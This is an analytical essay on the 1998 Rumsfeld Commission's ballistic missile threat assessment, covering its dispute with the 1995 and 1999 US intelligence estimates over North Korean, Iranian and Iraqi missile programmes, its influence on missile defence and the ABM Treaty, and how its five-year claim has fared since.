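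(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) ≈ 0.08

If analysts would detect a hidden programme only 20 per cent of the time, seeing nothing should lower their estimate of the chance that it exists from 30 per cent to about 26 per cent. When concealment is skilful, then, seeing nothing should give analysts little reassurance, but it shouldn't make them more worried. The initial 30 per cent has to come from other evidence, such as purchases abroad.

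In their 1999 letter, the commissioners recommended that the agencies deliberately collect information that would disprove a hypothesis, to guard against treating every lack of evidence as suspicious. They warned that this could waste scarce resources unless the agencies did it rigorously.

### Ships, sales and other countries' territory

A country might not need to build its own ICBM at all. The commissioners considered several other ways for it to threaten the United States:

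- It could buy complete missiles, as Saudi Arabia had.
- It could put its missiles in another country. Rumsfeld estimated that Iran would get about 1,500 km closer to the United States by basing them in Libya.
- It could test a missile on another country's territory, or use data from another country's tests.
- It could launch a shorter-range missile from a ship or an aircraft, and so threaten American territory without waiting for an ICBM.

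All of these would shorten warning time, and the commissioners' statement that there might be "little or no warning" depends largely on them. The commissioners did not publish a probability for any of these possibilities, and Garwin told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the commission "did not attach likelihood judgments" to its scenarios.

### The No Dong and the Taepo Dong 2

The commissioners' best evidence was North Korea's No Dong missile. North Korea had built it around an enlarged Scud engine and, as far as anyone knew, had tested the missile only once, in 1993. The agencies had expected any country to run a regular series of tests before it produced and deployed a missile, because the United States and the Soviet Union had done so. North Korea deployed the No Dong without such a series, and Garwin wrote that it sold substantial numbers of the missile without testing it again.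 According to Graham, the United States understood what had happened only about three years after the deployment.

The commissioners then considered the Taepo Dong 2. They had evidence that North Korea was working hard on the missile and had a well-developed test infrastructure, but they could not determine exactly how far the work had progressed. They judged that once the missile was ready, North Korea could fly it within six months of deciding to, and could deploy it rapidly if the test seemed to succeed. The United States would probably not learn of the decision much before the launch. Because the agencies had struggled so much with the No Dong, the commissioners concluded that there might be "very little warning" before North Korea deployed the Taepo Dong 2.

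The No Dong is strong evidence that the agencies could miss a deployment for years, and that North Korea would deploy a missile after only one test. But it was a medium-range missile, and it is only one case. The Ghauri, which Pakistan tested and deployed in 1998, was a version of the same missile, so it hardly counts as a second case.

Garwin did not believe that North Korea would deploy long-range missiles widely before a successful flight. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that this would be rash "even for these countries". He pointed out that American infrared satellites would detect a test of a multistage missile. The main disagreement was therefore about how soon deployment would follow the first test. The 1995 analysts expected at least five years to pass between flight testing and deployment, while the commissioners thought North Korea might deploy the missile almost at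 once.

The basic Taepo Dong 2 would have reached only Alaska and the westernmost Hawaiian islands. The commissioners thought lighter versions able to reach the western mainland would take longer to develop and would probably need another flight test. So North Korea could have deployed the basic missile in 1999 without proving the agencies' forecast about the 48 contiguous states wrong.

### Iran and Iraq

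The commissioners thought Iran's missile industry was more sophisticated than North Korea's because of long-term help from Russia and some help from China. But Iran had demonstrated less, and its Shahab 3, with about the same range as North Korea's No Dong, had not yet flown when they wrote their summary. Their five-year figure for Iran therefore depended more on what it could buy and whom it could learn from.

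The commissioners had less evidence to work from for Iraq, because United Nations inspections and sanctions had damaged its industry. But Iraqi engineers still had the knowledge gained from modifying Scuds before the 1991 Gulf War. The commissioners judged that once the UN lifted its controls, Iraq could pose an ICBM threat within ten years if it made a determined effort.

By the autumn of 1998, Rumsfeld was estimating five years for Iraq instead of ten, the same as for North Korea and Iran. He told both Senate committees that the ten-year estimate was based on continued sanctions and inspections, which now seemed likely to end. This does not fit the summary, in which Iraq begins its effort only after the controls have ended. Ending inspections might let Iraq start sooner, but it would not obviously halve the time Iraq needed to rebuild its factories.

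### What the commission found

The commissioners agreed on four conclusions. The missile threat was growing. It was broader, more mature and developing faster than the agencies had reported. The agencies were becoming less able to estimate it accurately and in time. And the United States could expect less warning. Their specific judgements about long-range missiles had different conditions attached:

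| Country | Judgement | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Any country with a well-developed industry based on the Scud | First flight of a long-range missile, up to ICBM range, within about five years | It decides to build one and uses the foreign help available |
| North Korea | Test flight of the Taepo Dong 2 within six months | The missile is ready and North Korea decides to test it |
| Iran | Demonstration of a missile of ICBM range within five years | It decides to proceed, or has already decided |
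| Iraq | An ICBM threat within ten years | The UN lifts its controls and Iraq makes a determined effort |

The commissioners' main conclusion was that the newer missile powers would have the ability to cause major destruction in the United States about five years after deciding to acquire it, or ten years after in Iraq's case. The United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. Graham told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the country could be "on a five-year clock" without knowing when it had started.

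The commission's conclusion about warning was also conditional. It said the United States "might well have little or no warning" before a missile was ready for use "under some plausible scenarios", such as a country buying a missile, launching one from a ship or testing one in another country. Its only recommendation was that the government review any analyses, practices and policies that depended on long warning, and revise them where appropriate.

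### How far they disagreed with the 1995 estimate

Garwin called the differences between the commission and the 1995 estimate "more apparent than real". The commissioners had judged that North Korea, Iran and Iraq could each develop an ICBM within five or ten years if they gave the work high enough priority, funded it fully and made good use of foreign help. They had not predicted that any of the three would do so. These conditions are stricter than a "decision", since a government can decide to build a missile and then fail to pay for it.

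He was right about the headlines, but not about how quickly a country could build an ICBM. The commission judged that North Korea or Iran could have one by 2010 if it decided to build one at any time before about 2005. This contradicted the 1995 analysts, who had judged that no country could plausibly have one until after 2010.

Garwin listed several points on which the commissioners had contradicted the estimate. The 1995 analysts had suggested that the agencies would first see signs of a new ICBM programme seven to fifteen years before deployment, which the commissioners thought far too optimistic. The analysts had called foreign assistance a "wild card", while the commissioners took it as given. The commissioners also "flatly disagreed" with the analysts' view that launching a ballistic missile from a ship or an aircraft was so difficult that it was highly unlikely to be tried.

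By 1998 the agencies' estimate for North Korea had moved closer to the commission's. Garwin told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the agencies had accepted, in their March 1998 report to Congress, that North Korea could deploy the Taepo Dong 2 as early as 2002. They still expected slower progress in other countries. On the day the commission reported, Tenet defended their longer timeline in a letter to members of Congress, according to the Arms Control Association.

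### Where "could" became a claim about intent

The commissioners sometimes judged what countries intended to do as well as what they could do. They wrote that North Korea and Iran each placed "a high priority on threatening U.S. territory" and were already pursuing advanced missiles for that purpose. If this was true, the two countries had in effect already made the decision from which the commissioners counted five years, and the conditional estimate became a forecast. Yet in the same summary the commissioners left open whether Iran had decided to build an ICBM, and allowed that both programmes might be aimed mainly at regional enemies.

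The commissioners gave weaker evidence about intent than about technology. They cited the extraordinary resources that both countries were devoting to missiles, and argued that countries with regional ambitions wanted a way to keep American forces out. But a government could also spend heavily on missiles to sell them or to threaten its neighbours. The public summary includes no direct evidence, such as a leader's orders or a programme plan, that either country was giving priority to American territory.

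The five-year figure involves a similar jump. The body of the summary gives five years as the time a country would need for the *first flight* of a long-range missile, while the main conclusion gives it as the time needed to be able to inflict *major destruction*. For both to be true, the country would need a biological or nuclear warhead ready by its first successful flight, and would have to be willing to rely on a missile that had flown once. The commissioners thought a few crude missiles would be enough for these countries, which makes the jump less unreasonable, but they did not estimate how long it would take to get from a first flight to a usable weapon.

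The commissioners had written only that there might be little or no warning in some scenarios. In September 1998, after North Korea had launched a three-stage rocket, Rumsfeld dropped those qualifications when he told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We are in an environment of little or no warning."

Rumsfeld was even firmer about a letter from General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Shelton thought it unlikely that a hostile country would use unconventional methods and foreign help to acquire an ICBM quickly and without detection. Rumsfeld answered, "We view it as a fact," and pointed out that countries were already using unconventional methods and receiving foreign help. But Shelton was judging whether all of these things would happen together and produce an undetected ICBM, which is much less likely than any one of them alone.

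Senator Carl Levin had the same difficulty when he asked whether the commission thought a country would deploy its own long-range missile without testing it anywhere. Rumsfeld said the answer was yes to "almost every piece" of the question, but he could not recall whether the commissioners had considered the pieces together. Graham gave Shelton a better answer, saying that if one replaced "ICBM" with "medium-range missile", the supposedly unlikely event had already happened with the No Dong.

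Critics accused the commissioners of describing the worst case. Thielmann wrote in *Rumsfeld Reprise* that Rumsfeld, in his work on missiles, had often favoured "highly unlikely worst-case scenarios" over the considered views of intelligence professionals. Rumsfeld told the Senate Armed Services Committee that anyone who called the report worst-case had not read it, and cited the members' experience and their unanimity. Neither point rebuts the criticism, because nine experienced people can agree on a worst case. A better defence is that the commissioners did not assume the worst about everything. They expected North Korea to test the Taepo Dong 2, and they estimated that Iraq would need ten years to develop a long-range missile. But they did assume that a hostile country would be determined, would get plenty of help and would hide its work well, and they left readers to judge how likely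 that was.

Garwin told Frontline in 2002 that the commission had been "quite precise" that it was describing what could happen, not what was likely. That is a fair account of its method, but the public summary doesn't plainly say so. In the same interview, he conceded that perhaps the commissioners should have written that the threat was "possible but not likely", though it is doubtful that all nine would have signed that.

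## How did official missile estimates change after 1998?

The commissioners had taken no position on missile defence, but its supporters in Congress used the report to argue for it on the day it appeared. Cerniello reported in *Rumsfeld Panel Releases Report on Missile Threat to U.S.* that Spence said the report reinforced his views on the urgency of committing to deployment, and that Weldon said it confirmed the need to move forward.

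Some of the commission's qualifications were dropped almost as quickly. In *The Rumsfeld Commision Corrects Faulty Assesment*, Spring (1998) wrote for the Heritage Foundation that a Third World country could deploy a missile against the United States in as little as five years, and that American officials "would have no way of knowing about it" until the threat had materialised. The commissioners had written that the government *might* not know for *several* of those years. Spring urged senators to take up a bill by the Republican Thad Cochran that would make it national policy to deploy a missile defence as soon as technology allowed. A minority of senators had blocked the bill earlier in 1998, before the commission reported. Spring also argued that Congress could ignore the ABM Treaty because the Soviet Union no longer existed.

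The administration kept its plan to decide in 2000 whether to deploy a missile defence by 2003. In the letter defending his agency's longer timeline, Tenet conceded only that analysts should keep challenging their assumptions where evidence was limited and the stakes were high.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff were sceptical too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies* (1999) reprints parts of the letter Shelton sent to Senator James Inhofe on 24 August 1998. The Chiefs remained confident that the agencies could give the necessary warning of the "indigenous development and deployment" of an ICBM by a hostile state, and they thought keeping to the ABM Treaty still served American interests. Rumsfeld later said he agreed about indigenous programmes, but that there weren't any, since every country of concern was getting foreign help. However, the Chiefs had considered foreign help as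 part of the quick, undetected route to an ICBM, which they thought unlikely.

A week after Shelton wrote, North Korea launched a rocket over Japan.

### The launch of 31 August

The rocket was a Taepo Dong 1 carrying a small satellite. Its stages separated, but the third failed while its engine was burning, and the satellite never reached orbit.

Robert Walpole, the national intelligence officer for strategic and nuclear programmes, told the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee (2000) that the Taepo Dong 1 test had not surprised American analysts, but the missile's third stage had. They knew it as a two-stage, medium-range missile, and Walpole told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that they did not learn of the extra stage until a few days after the flight.

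A third stage can let a medium-range missile carry a small load much further. In *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), the National Intelligence Council judged that a converted Taepo Dong 1 could deliver a light payload to the United States if it had a working third stage and a warhead able to survive re-entry. About two-thirds of the payload's mass would have to be structure to protect it during re-entry. The rest was probably too little for an early nuclear weapon, though enough for a biological or chemical one, and the missile would be so inaccurate that it would probably miss even a large city. Critics called this imagined weapon the "golf ball of death", Thielmann recalled.

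Supporters of the commission treated the launch as vindication, and they were right that it supported the commission's warning that the agencies were losing the ability to follow such programmes. Less than seven weeks after that warning, North Korea flew something the agencies did not know it had. It also showed that it could make stages separate in flight, one of the harder steps towards an ICBM.

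The launch is weaker evidence that the agencies had underestimated how fast North Korea was developing missiles. In 1994 they had judged that the Taepo Dong 1 could fly that year and that tests of the larger Taepo Dong 2 would begin within a few years. The Taepo Dong 1 did not fly until 1998, and the Taepo Dong 2 had still not flown. The National Intelligence Council concluded that analysts had expected the tests too early, and that they had been roughly right about when North Korea would have a rocket that could carry a payload 5,500 km but wrong about which rocket it would be.

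Senator Fred Thompson told the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee that the facts always seemed "a little worse" than expected when they came out. The late tests were a counterexample, but people pay little attention when a launch does not happen.

The agencies did not change their forecasts immediately. In a speech on 17 September 1998, Walpole still thought it unlikely that any country other than North Korea would develop and deploy an ICBM able to reach the United States within a decade. He promised five years' warning before deployment, unless a country bought a missile or a missile factory, or converted a space rocket. In an update the following month, however, the agencies began to date a threat from a missile's first successful flight test instead of its deployment.

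### What the 1999 estimate counted as a threat

The agencies released the unclassified summary of a new NIE on 9 September 1999. They projected that by 2015 North Korea would most likely have joined Russia and China in threatening the United States with ICBMs, that Iran probably would have too, and that Iraq might have. In 1995 they had written that no new country would have such a missile. Much of the difference comes from three changes in definitions.

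The analysts identified ways a country could acquire an ICBM and then judged how likely each one was. Walpole (1999) explained in *Prepared Testimony by Robert Walpole Before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee Hearing* that earlier intelligence reports had concentrated on the most likely outcomes, while the Rumsfeld Commission had considered only what a country could do. To get beyond their usual assumptions, the agencies asked missile contractors to design rockets that hostile countries might build. They also asked political and economic specialists what might lead Russia to sell an ICBM, and had former commissioners read the drafts. These steps partly met the Gates panel's recommendation for an outside Red Team.

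Most analysts believed that Iraq could test an ICBM with a light payload within a few years if it began at once, but none thought it likely to test one able to threaten the United States by 2005. They disagreed about Iran. Some thought a test was likely before 2010, others put the chance by then at no better than even, and a few put it below even by 2015. Walpole told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the analysts agreed more about what countries could do, which they could judge from infrastructure and past performance, than about what countries were likely to do.

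The agencies began dating a threat from a missile's first flight test instead of its deployment, because a new missile power might test a missile once and then threaten an enemy with one or two, without ever deploying a force as the Soviet Union had. By their own account, this made the projected dates "a few years" earlier. In Senate testimony, Cirincione (2000) put the difference at five years, the gap between first test and deployment in earlier estimates.

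The new milestone, which the agencies called "initial threat availability", was also rather vague. Thielmann asked whether it required a fully successful flight, and whether a government would trust its missile after just one. The summary mostly refers to a "first flight test", while Walpole spoke of the first *successful* one. The difference mattered for the Taepo Dong 1, whose only flight had failed.

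North Korea had deployed the No Dong after a single known test, which supported the change. Cirincione offered India's Agni as a counterexample. India had begun the programme in the mid-1980s, tested one version in February 1994 and a longer-range one in April 1999, and said it intended to deploy the missile, but had not started production by February 2000. The Heritage Foundation pointed to Pakistan, which responded to India's April test with two of its own within days, and argued that proven Chinese and North Korean technology had made this possible. The evidence from these cases was mixed, and none of the missiles was an ICBM.

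The estimates now counted missiles that could reach any of the 50 states, including those able to reach only Alaska or Hawaii, rather than just the 48 contiguous states. Cirincione calculated that this cut the required range by some 5,000 km, the distance from Seattle to the western tip of the Aleutian Islands. Walpole denied that the agencies were exploiting the Aleutians. He told the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee that the classified version had charts of range against payload, marked with cities from Anchorage and Honolulu to Atlanta and Miami.

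Cirincione's figure is too high if the target is a city. Anchorage is roughly 5,600 km from North Korea's east coast launch site and Seattle is roughly 7,900 km away, so the required range fell by about 2,300 km, which is still a large reduction. The change was also overdue, since the Gates panel had already called it foolish to neglect Alaska and Hawaii.

Walpole's list of the three main changes left this one out and instead included the extension of the forecast from 2010 to 2015, which Cirincione did not list. Together, the two lists contain four changes, all of which tended to make the threat look larger or nearer.

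### Two missiles under two standards

The table applies both standards to the same missiles to show how much the definitions mattered. It uses the 1999 analysts' judgements of range. It assumes that each version of the Taepo Dong 2 first flew in 1999, when most analysts expected a test, and that deployment would follow five years later.

| Missile | 1995 standard: deployed, can reach the 48 states | 1999 standard: flight-tested, can reach any state |
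|---|---|---|
| Taepo Dong 1, three stages | No threat expected, because North Korea was unlikely to make it a weapon | Could become a threat with a light payload, once a flight succeeded |
| Taepo Dong 2, two stages, payload of several hundred kg | Never a threat, because it reaches only Alaska and Hawaii | Threat from 1999 |
| Taepo Dong 2, two stages, lighter payload | Threat to the western states from 2004 | Threat from 1999 |
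| Taepo Dong 2, three stages | Threat to all 48 states from 2004 | Threat to all 50 states from 1999 |

Cirincione argued that the new definitions accounted for "almost all" of the difference between the 1999 estimate and earlier ones. He was right about the first two rows and largely right about Iran. The agencies thought Iran could test an ICBM with a heavier payload between 2005 and 2010. Adding five years for deployment gives a date between 2010 and 2015, after the period the 1995 estimate covered.

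But the last two rows show a real change in the agencies' judgment. If North Korea had deployed a missile in 2004 that could reach Seattle, the 1995 forecast would have been wrong by its own definitions. In September 1998 Walpole had given the Taepo Dong 2 a range of 4,000 to 6,000 km, enough to reach Alaska and Hawaii. A year later the agencies said a three-stage version could reach anywhere in the United States. North Korea had just flown an unexpected third stage on another missile, so they had good reason to consider one for the Taepo Dong 2.

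### The dissent and the argument over "could"

Not all the agencies liked the new approach. A bracketed sentence near the start of the 1999 summary records the view of "some analysts" that the prominence given to what countries "could" develop "gives more credence than is warranted to developments that may prove implausible". Walpole told senators that this was the view of one agency, which he did not name. The dissent concerned this emphasis rather than any missile's range or date.

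Thielmann, who ran the office for missile proliferation in the State Department's intelligence bureau until 2002, later made the same complaint in more detail. He pointed out that the first key point on North Korea was that it could convert the Taepo Dong 1 into an ICBM, while the rocket's failure to put its satellite into orbit appeared much further into the document. His example from Iraq is less fair, because he quoted the judgement that Iraq could test an ICBM with a light payload within a few years but left out its opening words, "Although less likely".

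Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, read the estimate much as the dissenters had feared. Before Walpole spoke, Helms predicted that Walpole would make clear that North Korea could "right now" convert the Taepo Dong 1 to drop anthrax on the United States. Walpole testified that North Korea was much more likely to arm the Taepo Dong 2, and that analysts disagreed about Iran. Helms then summed up the testimony: North Korea was a threat now, and Iran would be one in the next ten years. But he had favoured missile defence for years and might have said this whatever the agencies had written.

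The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (1999), a Washington research institute, called the estimate "sober, balanced" the day after its release, but thought it might overstate threats from the third world. Cirincione, who ran the institute's non-proliferation project, said more bluntly in the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Threat to U.S. ‘Serious,’ Report Warns* that intelligence officials had been "hedging their bets" since the Rumsfeld report, describing threats that might conceivably appear instead of those they actually expected.

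By February 2000, when he testified to the Senate, he was calling the practice the "could standard". He objected that "could" was highly ambiguous, since some people took it to mean "remotely possible" and others "will".

Cirincione's better argument was that the analysts had treated politics selectively. In 1995 they had discounted Japan, India and Israel because these countries were unlikely to want an ICBM. In 1999 they projected what North Korea, Iran and Iraq would build "independent of significant political and economic changes", a strong assumption to make for fifteen years. He pointed out that India, Brazil, Argentina, Egypt, South Africa and perhaps Libya had been involved in long-range missile programmes in the mid-1980s, and that all but India had since given them up. A 1985 estimate of what could happen might have included all of them.

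Walpole himself gave a similar example from earlier in his career, when he helped to stop the Condor II, a missile that Argentina, Iraq and Egypt were developing together. He told Helms it would have made the Taepo Dong 1 "look like a toy". Yet the 1999 analysts did not assume that non-proliferation efforts would stop other missile programs.

On 17 September 1999, eight days after the summary came out, the administration announced that it would ease sanctions on North Korea, which had pledged to stop testing long-range missiles. The analysts had partly allowed for this, since they expected a Taepo Dong 2 test that year "unless delayed for political reasons". Cirincione complained that they had not mentioned the negotiations or considered how much a deal might matter.

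Walpole argued that an honest and thorough analysis needed both kinds of judgement. When Thompson suggested to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee that the agencies had changed their standard, or added to it, Walpole replied, "we added a standard." He was annoyed that a man at the Carnegie Endowment had told a newspaper the agencies considered only what countries could do. Walpole telephoned him to object, and the man admitted he had not yet read the estimate.

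Walpole also gave a practical reason. He wished an analyst had pointed out before August 1998 that North Korea might add a third stage to the Taepo Dong 1. The agencies had therefore decided first to set out what might happen, and then to "step back and evaluate the likelihood". This is a good reason to study possibilities, but it doesn't answer the dissenting agency, which objected to how prominently the estimate displayed them.

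In the 1999 estimate, the agencies added missiles that countries could develop to those they were likely to develop. They also replaced two standards used in 1995, dating a threat from a missile's first flight test instead of its deployment and counting missiles that could reach any of the 50 states instead of only the 48 contiguous ones. Readers who wanted to compare the two estimates had to adjust for these changes themselves.

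The Heritage Foundation criticized the new estimate from the other side. It thought the estimate much better than the 1995 one but less credible than the Rumsfeld report, partly because the agencies had not considered that a country might test or base its missiles in another country. North Korea, for example, could technically keep its promise by sending a Taepo Dong 2 to Iran or Pakistan for testing. Heritage also accused the agencies of rejecting "outright" the danger of an accidental Russian or Chinese launch, but they had called a Russian one highly unlikely "so long as current technical and procedural safeguards are in place". Cirincione, who disagreed with Heritage on most other points, also thought the agencies had paid too little attention to a possible breakdown of control in Russia.

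Rumsfeld seemed satisfied. Walpole told Helms that Rumsfeld had sent a fax praising the report, though he had so far seen only the unclassified version. Walpole added that the agencies now judged that countries could develop missiles even faster than the five years the commission had estimated.

The estimate also gave opponents of missile defence an argument, because the agencies wrote that countries such as North Korea could develop decoys and other countermeasures by the time they flight-tested their missiles. Walpole acknowledged that the agencies had not judged how likely this was, since a country would not need to choose its countermeasures until it knew what defence it faced. Despite his doubts about judging threats by what "could" happen, Cirincione treated the finding on countermeasures as one of the estimate's most important.

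Senator Carl Levin drew attention to the agencies' judgment that an attack on American territory with a weapon of mass destruction was probably more likely to come by some means other than a missile, and most likely from a non-state group. Under Levin's questioning, Walpole agreed that a missile defence would not stop a truck, a ship or a plane.

### The effects on missile defence

Clinton signed the National Missile Defense Act in July 1999, before the agencies published their 1999 estimate, so that estimate cannot have led to the Act. Cochran told the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee that the Act made it national policy to deploy a defence against a limited missile attack as soon as technologically possible.

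The Rumsfeld report and the North Korean launch are more likely explanations. Clinton had vetoed a deployment requirement in 1995, and senators had blocked Cochran's similar bill in the first half of 1998. Thielmann wrote that the report and the launch together created a "political tidal wave". The two came so close together that nobody can say how much either would have achieved alone. Walpole (2000) wrote in *Statement for the Record* that the launch had "moved earlier projections of the threat from hypothetical to real". The act's wording must also have helped, because "as soon as technologically possible" committed Clinton to much less than the 2003 deadline he had vetoed.

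The administration also had its own motives. Thielmann wrote that it expected to need some kind of missile defence to get Congress to approve further cuts in nuclear weapons. Cirincione (2000), in *Assessing the Assessment*, traced the deployment decision due in summer 2000 to the "3+3" policy announced during the 1996 election campaign, two years before the commission reported.

Clinton postponed the decision on deploying a national missile defense, even though the official estimate ranked a North Korean ICBM among the most likely threats. North Korea was still observing its freeze on missile tests, and the defense technology was unproven. An interceptor had hit its target in October 1999, but that target carried a GPS receiver that reported its location, and the next interceptor missed in January 2000.

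Official language about the threat nevertheless became firmer. In August 2001 McLaughlin, by then deputy director of the CIA, said that some emerging missile states had "already decided" to develop ICBMs. The State Department's intelligence bureau was the only agency to disagree publicly. Tom Fingar, one of its senior officials, had told a Senate committee that February that among the states seeking long-range ballistic missiles, only North Korea could potentially threaten the American homeland with them that decade, and only if it abandoned its freeze.

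President George W. Bush, who had made Rumsfeld his defence secretary, announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it did so in June 2002. North Korea had still not tested the Taepo Dong 2, so Bush was not forced into the decision by a new missile.

Thielmann argued that the Rumsfeld report "helped kill" the treaty. That is plausible, but the treaty would probably have ended without it. Prominent Republicans had been attacking the treaty since at least 1995, and their party won the presidency in 2000. The commission gave them a unanimous finding, signed by members whom Democrats had nominated, that the country might not have the long warning that "3+3" depended on. Thielmann also noted that Bush had not yet chosen a design for the defence, so he could not name a system that the treaty prevented him from building.

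START II would have roughly halved American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, but Russia had said it would implement the treaty only if the United States adhered to the ABM Treaty. When the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, START II ended too.

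## Was the Commission proved right?

When the ABM Treaty ended in June 2002, none of the countries that worried the commissioners had flown an ICBM. One of them, North Korea, flew its first in July 2017, nineteen years after the commission reported. Iraq had not tested one when American forces invaded in 2003, nor had Iran when the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026.

The agencies' 1995 forecast had a deadline, so these dates are enough to judge it. The commission counted its five years from a country's decision to acquire long-range missiles, and outsiders do not know when, or whether, the leaders of North Korea or Iran made that decision.

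### The record since 1999

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1999 | North Korea pledges to stop testing long-range missiles |
| March 2003 | The United States invades Iraq |
| July 2006 | The Taepo Dong 2 fails within a minute of its first launch |
| February 2009 | Iran puts its first satellite into orbit |
| December 2012 | North Korea puts its first satellite into orbit |
| July 2017 | North Korea flies its first ICBM, the Hwasong-14 |
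| November 2017 | North Korea flies the larger Hwasong-15, which seems able to reach the whole United States |
| February 2026 | The United States and Israel begin strikes on Iran |

North Korea flew no long-range missile for almost seven years after its pledge. In May 2001 its leader, Kim Jong Il, extended the pledge to 2003, provided that talks with the United States continued. But the pledge covered only flights, so his engineers could keep working on the missiles. In the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat Through 2015* (2002), the public summary of a later NIE, the agencies judged that the Taepo Dong 2 might be ready to fly and that North Korea was probably still improving it.

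By January 2002, US intelligence agencies had raised their estimate of the Taepodong-2's range. They thought the missile could carry several hundred kilograms up to 10,000 km with two stages and 15,000 km with three, although it had not yet flown. Its first flight, in July 2006, failed after about 40 seconds. North Korea launched related rockets in April 2009 and April 2012, and both failed. A third reached orbit in December 2012.

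A country that can reach orbit does not necessarily have an ICBM. The National Intelligence Council pointed out in 1999 that a government can use a satellite launch to test a missile's engines, staging and usually guidance, but cannot disguise a test of a warhead's re-entry as a satellite launch.

The Hwasong-14, the ICBM that North Korea tested in 2017, was a different missile from the Taepo Dong 2, and smaller, so a truck could carry it. Many outside engineers trace its main engine to a Soviet design much more advanced than the Scud's. If they are right, North Korea got its ICBM by replacing Scud technology instead of developing it further, and it used the kind of foreign technology the commissioners had emphasised.

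North Korea also tested its ICBMs quickly, flying the Hwasong-14 twice in July 2017 and the Hwasong-15 once that November. It then flew no ICBM for more than four years. All three missiles went almost straight up and came down in the sea nearby, so none tested re-entry on the path a real attack would follow. Such brief testing resembles the No Dong's history much more than the long Soviet and American test programmes that the 1995 analysts had in mind, which counts in the commissioners' favour.

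North Korea's ICBM force is still small. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in *Golden Dome Missile Threats* (2025), a one-page chart, that North Korea had ten or fewer ICBMs and projected that it would have 50 by 2035. The agency also judged that North Korea had successfully tested missiles with enough range to reach the entire United States.

Iran first flew its Shahab 3, a version of the No Dong, in July 1998, a week after the commission reported. It launched its first satellite in 2009 on a small rocket, and the satellite weighed less than 30 kg. Iran has since built larger launchers, but it is not known to have flown one as a missile. In February 2026 its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran deliberately limited the range of its missiles to less than 2,000 km (Landay, Pamuk and Slattery, 2026, *Donald Trump's Iranian missile claim unsupported by US intelligence, say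 sources*).

### Thielmann's case

Thielmann assessed the report in the summer of 2003, when the five years covered by its main judgement had passed. No new missile power had flown an ICBM, or even a missile with half an ICBM's range. North Korea and Iran had no missiles in service that could fly further than about 1,300 km. No country had launched a missile at the United States from a ship or moved one to another country's territory, although the commissioners had warned that either might happen.

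He tentatively concluded that the commissioners had been wrong about whether these countries intended to deploy ICBMs, how quickly they could do so, or possibly both. Elsewhere in the same article, though, he described the report as "spectacularly wrong about its principal premise".

His explanation was that the commissioners had assumed a country could move quickly and directly from a Scud to an ICBM. Even the most advanced industrial countries had suffered serious setbacks in developing ICBMs, and a new missile power had to master staging, guidance and re-entry while most possible suppliers had pledged not to help. North Korea's launches in 2006 and 2009 supported his explanation. The country had achieved stage separation in 1998, but it took another fourteen years to put a satellite into orbit.

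Thielmann's case depends on when the five years began. If North Korea decided to build an ICBM only in 2001, the period in the commissioners' estimate would have run until 2006. He counted from 1998 because the commissioners had written that North Korea and Iran were "even now pursuing" missiles to threaten American territory. That was a fair reading, though in the same summary they had left open whether Iran had decided to build an ICBM.

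He also left out the possibility that North Korea wanted an ICBM and could have flown one by 2003, but thought it could get more from the United States by not flying it. The agencies' view in 2002 that the Taepo Dong 2 might be ready is some evidence for this. The missile's failure in 2006, after four more years, is evidence against it. How much the failure counts depends on which version of the commission's claim one tests, since the commissioners had given five years both for a first flight and for the ability to inflict major destruction. A launch that fails after 40 seconds may count as a first flight, but it does not show that a country can inflict such destruction.

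### Can the five-year claim fail?

Garwin had in effect answered Thielmann a year earlier, when he told Frontline that the commissioners had described what could happen, not what was likely. If the five-year estimate applied only to a well-funded, high-priority programme with foreign help, the absence of a missile does not show that the estimate was wrong.

Each condition can be used to explain why no missile appeared. If North Korea flew no ICBM in five years, it may not have decided to build one, it may have been unable to pay for one (Garwin himself called the country bankrupt), or it may have received too little help. Someone willing to use all of these explanations can defend the five-year figure no matter how many years pass without a missile.

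The claim is still testable in principle. If archives one day showed that North Korea's leader ordered an ICBM in 1996, gave the project's managers all the money and foreign engineers they asked for, and had nothing ready to fly by 2006, the commissioners would have been wrong about North Korea. But nobody outside the country has such records.

In the meantime, a missing missile is still some evidence, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Let *d* be the chance that a country had decided by 1998 to build an ICBM, and *s* the chance that it flies one within five years of deciding. Leaving later decisions aside, the chance of seeing no flight by 2003 is:

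P(no flight) = 1 − d × s

Suppose a supporter of the commission puts *s* at 80 per cent and a sceptic puts it at 10 per cent (both figures are invented). If the country had almost certainly decided, so that *d* is 90 per cent, the probability of no flight in five years is 28 per cent on the supporter's estimate and 91 per cent on the sceptic's. Five years without a flight is then more than three times as likely if the sceptic is right. If *d* is only 20 per cent, the two probabilities are 84 and 98 per cent, and five years without a flight hardly helps to choose between them.

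Garwin's reply works well if *d* was low. But the commissioners had written that North Korea and Iran placed a high priority on threatening American territory, which implies that *d* was high. Garwin cannot easily defend both the five-year figure and that claim about intent unless he argues that North Korea's pledge stopped a test that would otherwise have happened.

Wolfowitz did not use Garwin's defense. He told Frontline in 2002 that "we know absolutely" that countries such as North Korea were spending a large part of their national wealth to be able to attack the United States with missiles. On that view, they had already decided to build the missiles, and Thielmann could fairly start counting the years.

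### When did the clock start?

For North Korea, three starting dates are defensible, and they give very different results:

- In 1994 the agencies judged that it was developing the Taepo Dong 2, which could reach parts of the United States. From then it took about 12 years to fly that missile and 23 to fly an ICBM that worked.
- In July 1998 the commissioners wrote that it was already pursuing missiles to threaten American territory. From then it took 8 years and 19 years.
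- In December 2011 Kim Jong Un succeeded his father. From then it took five and a half years to fly the Hwasong-14.

The commission's estimate is almost exact if counted from the last date, and there is some reason to count from there, since the new leader tested missiles far more often than his father had. But he inherited several decades of work, including a rocket that reached orbit a year after he took over, so he started with much more than Scud technology. Choosing the starting date after seeing the result also makes it easy to find one that fits.

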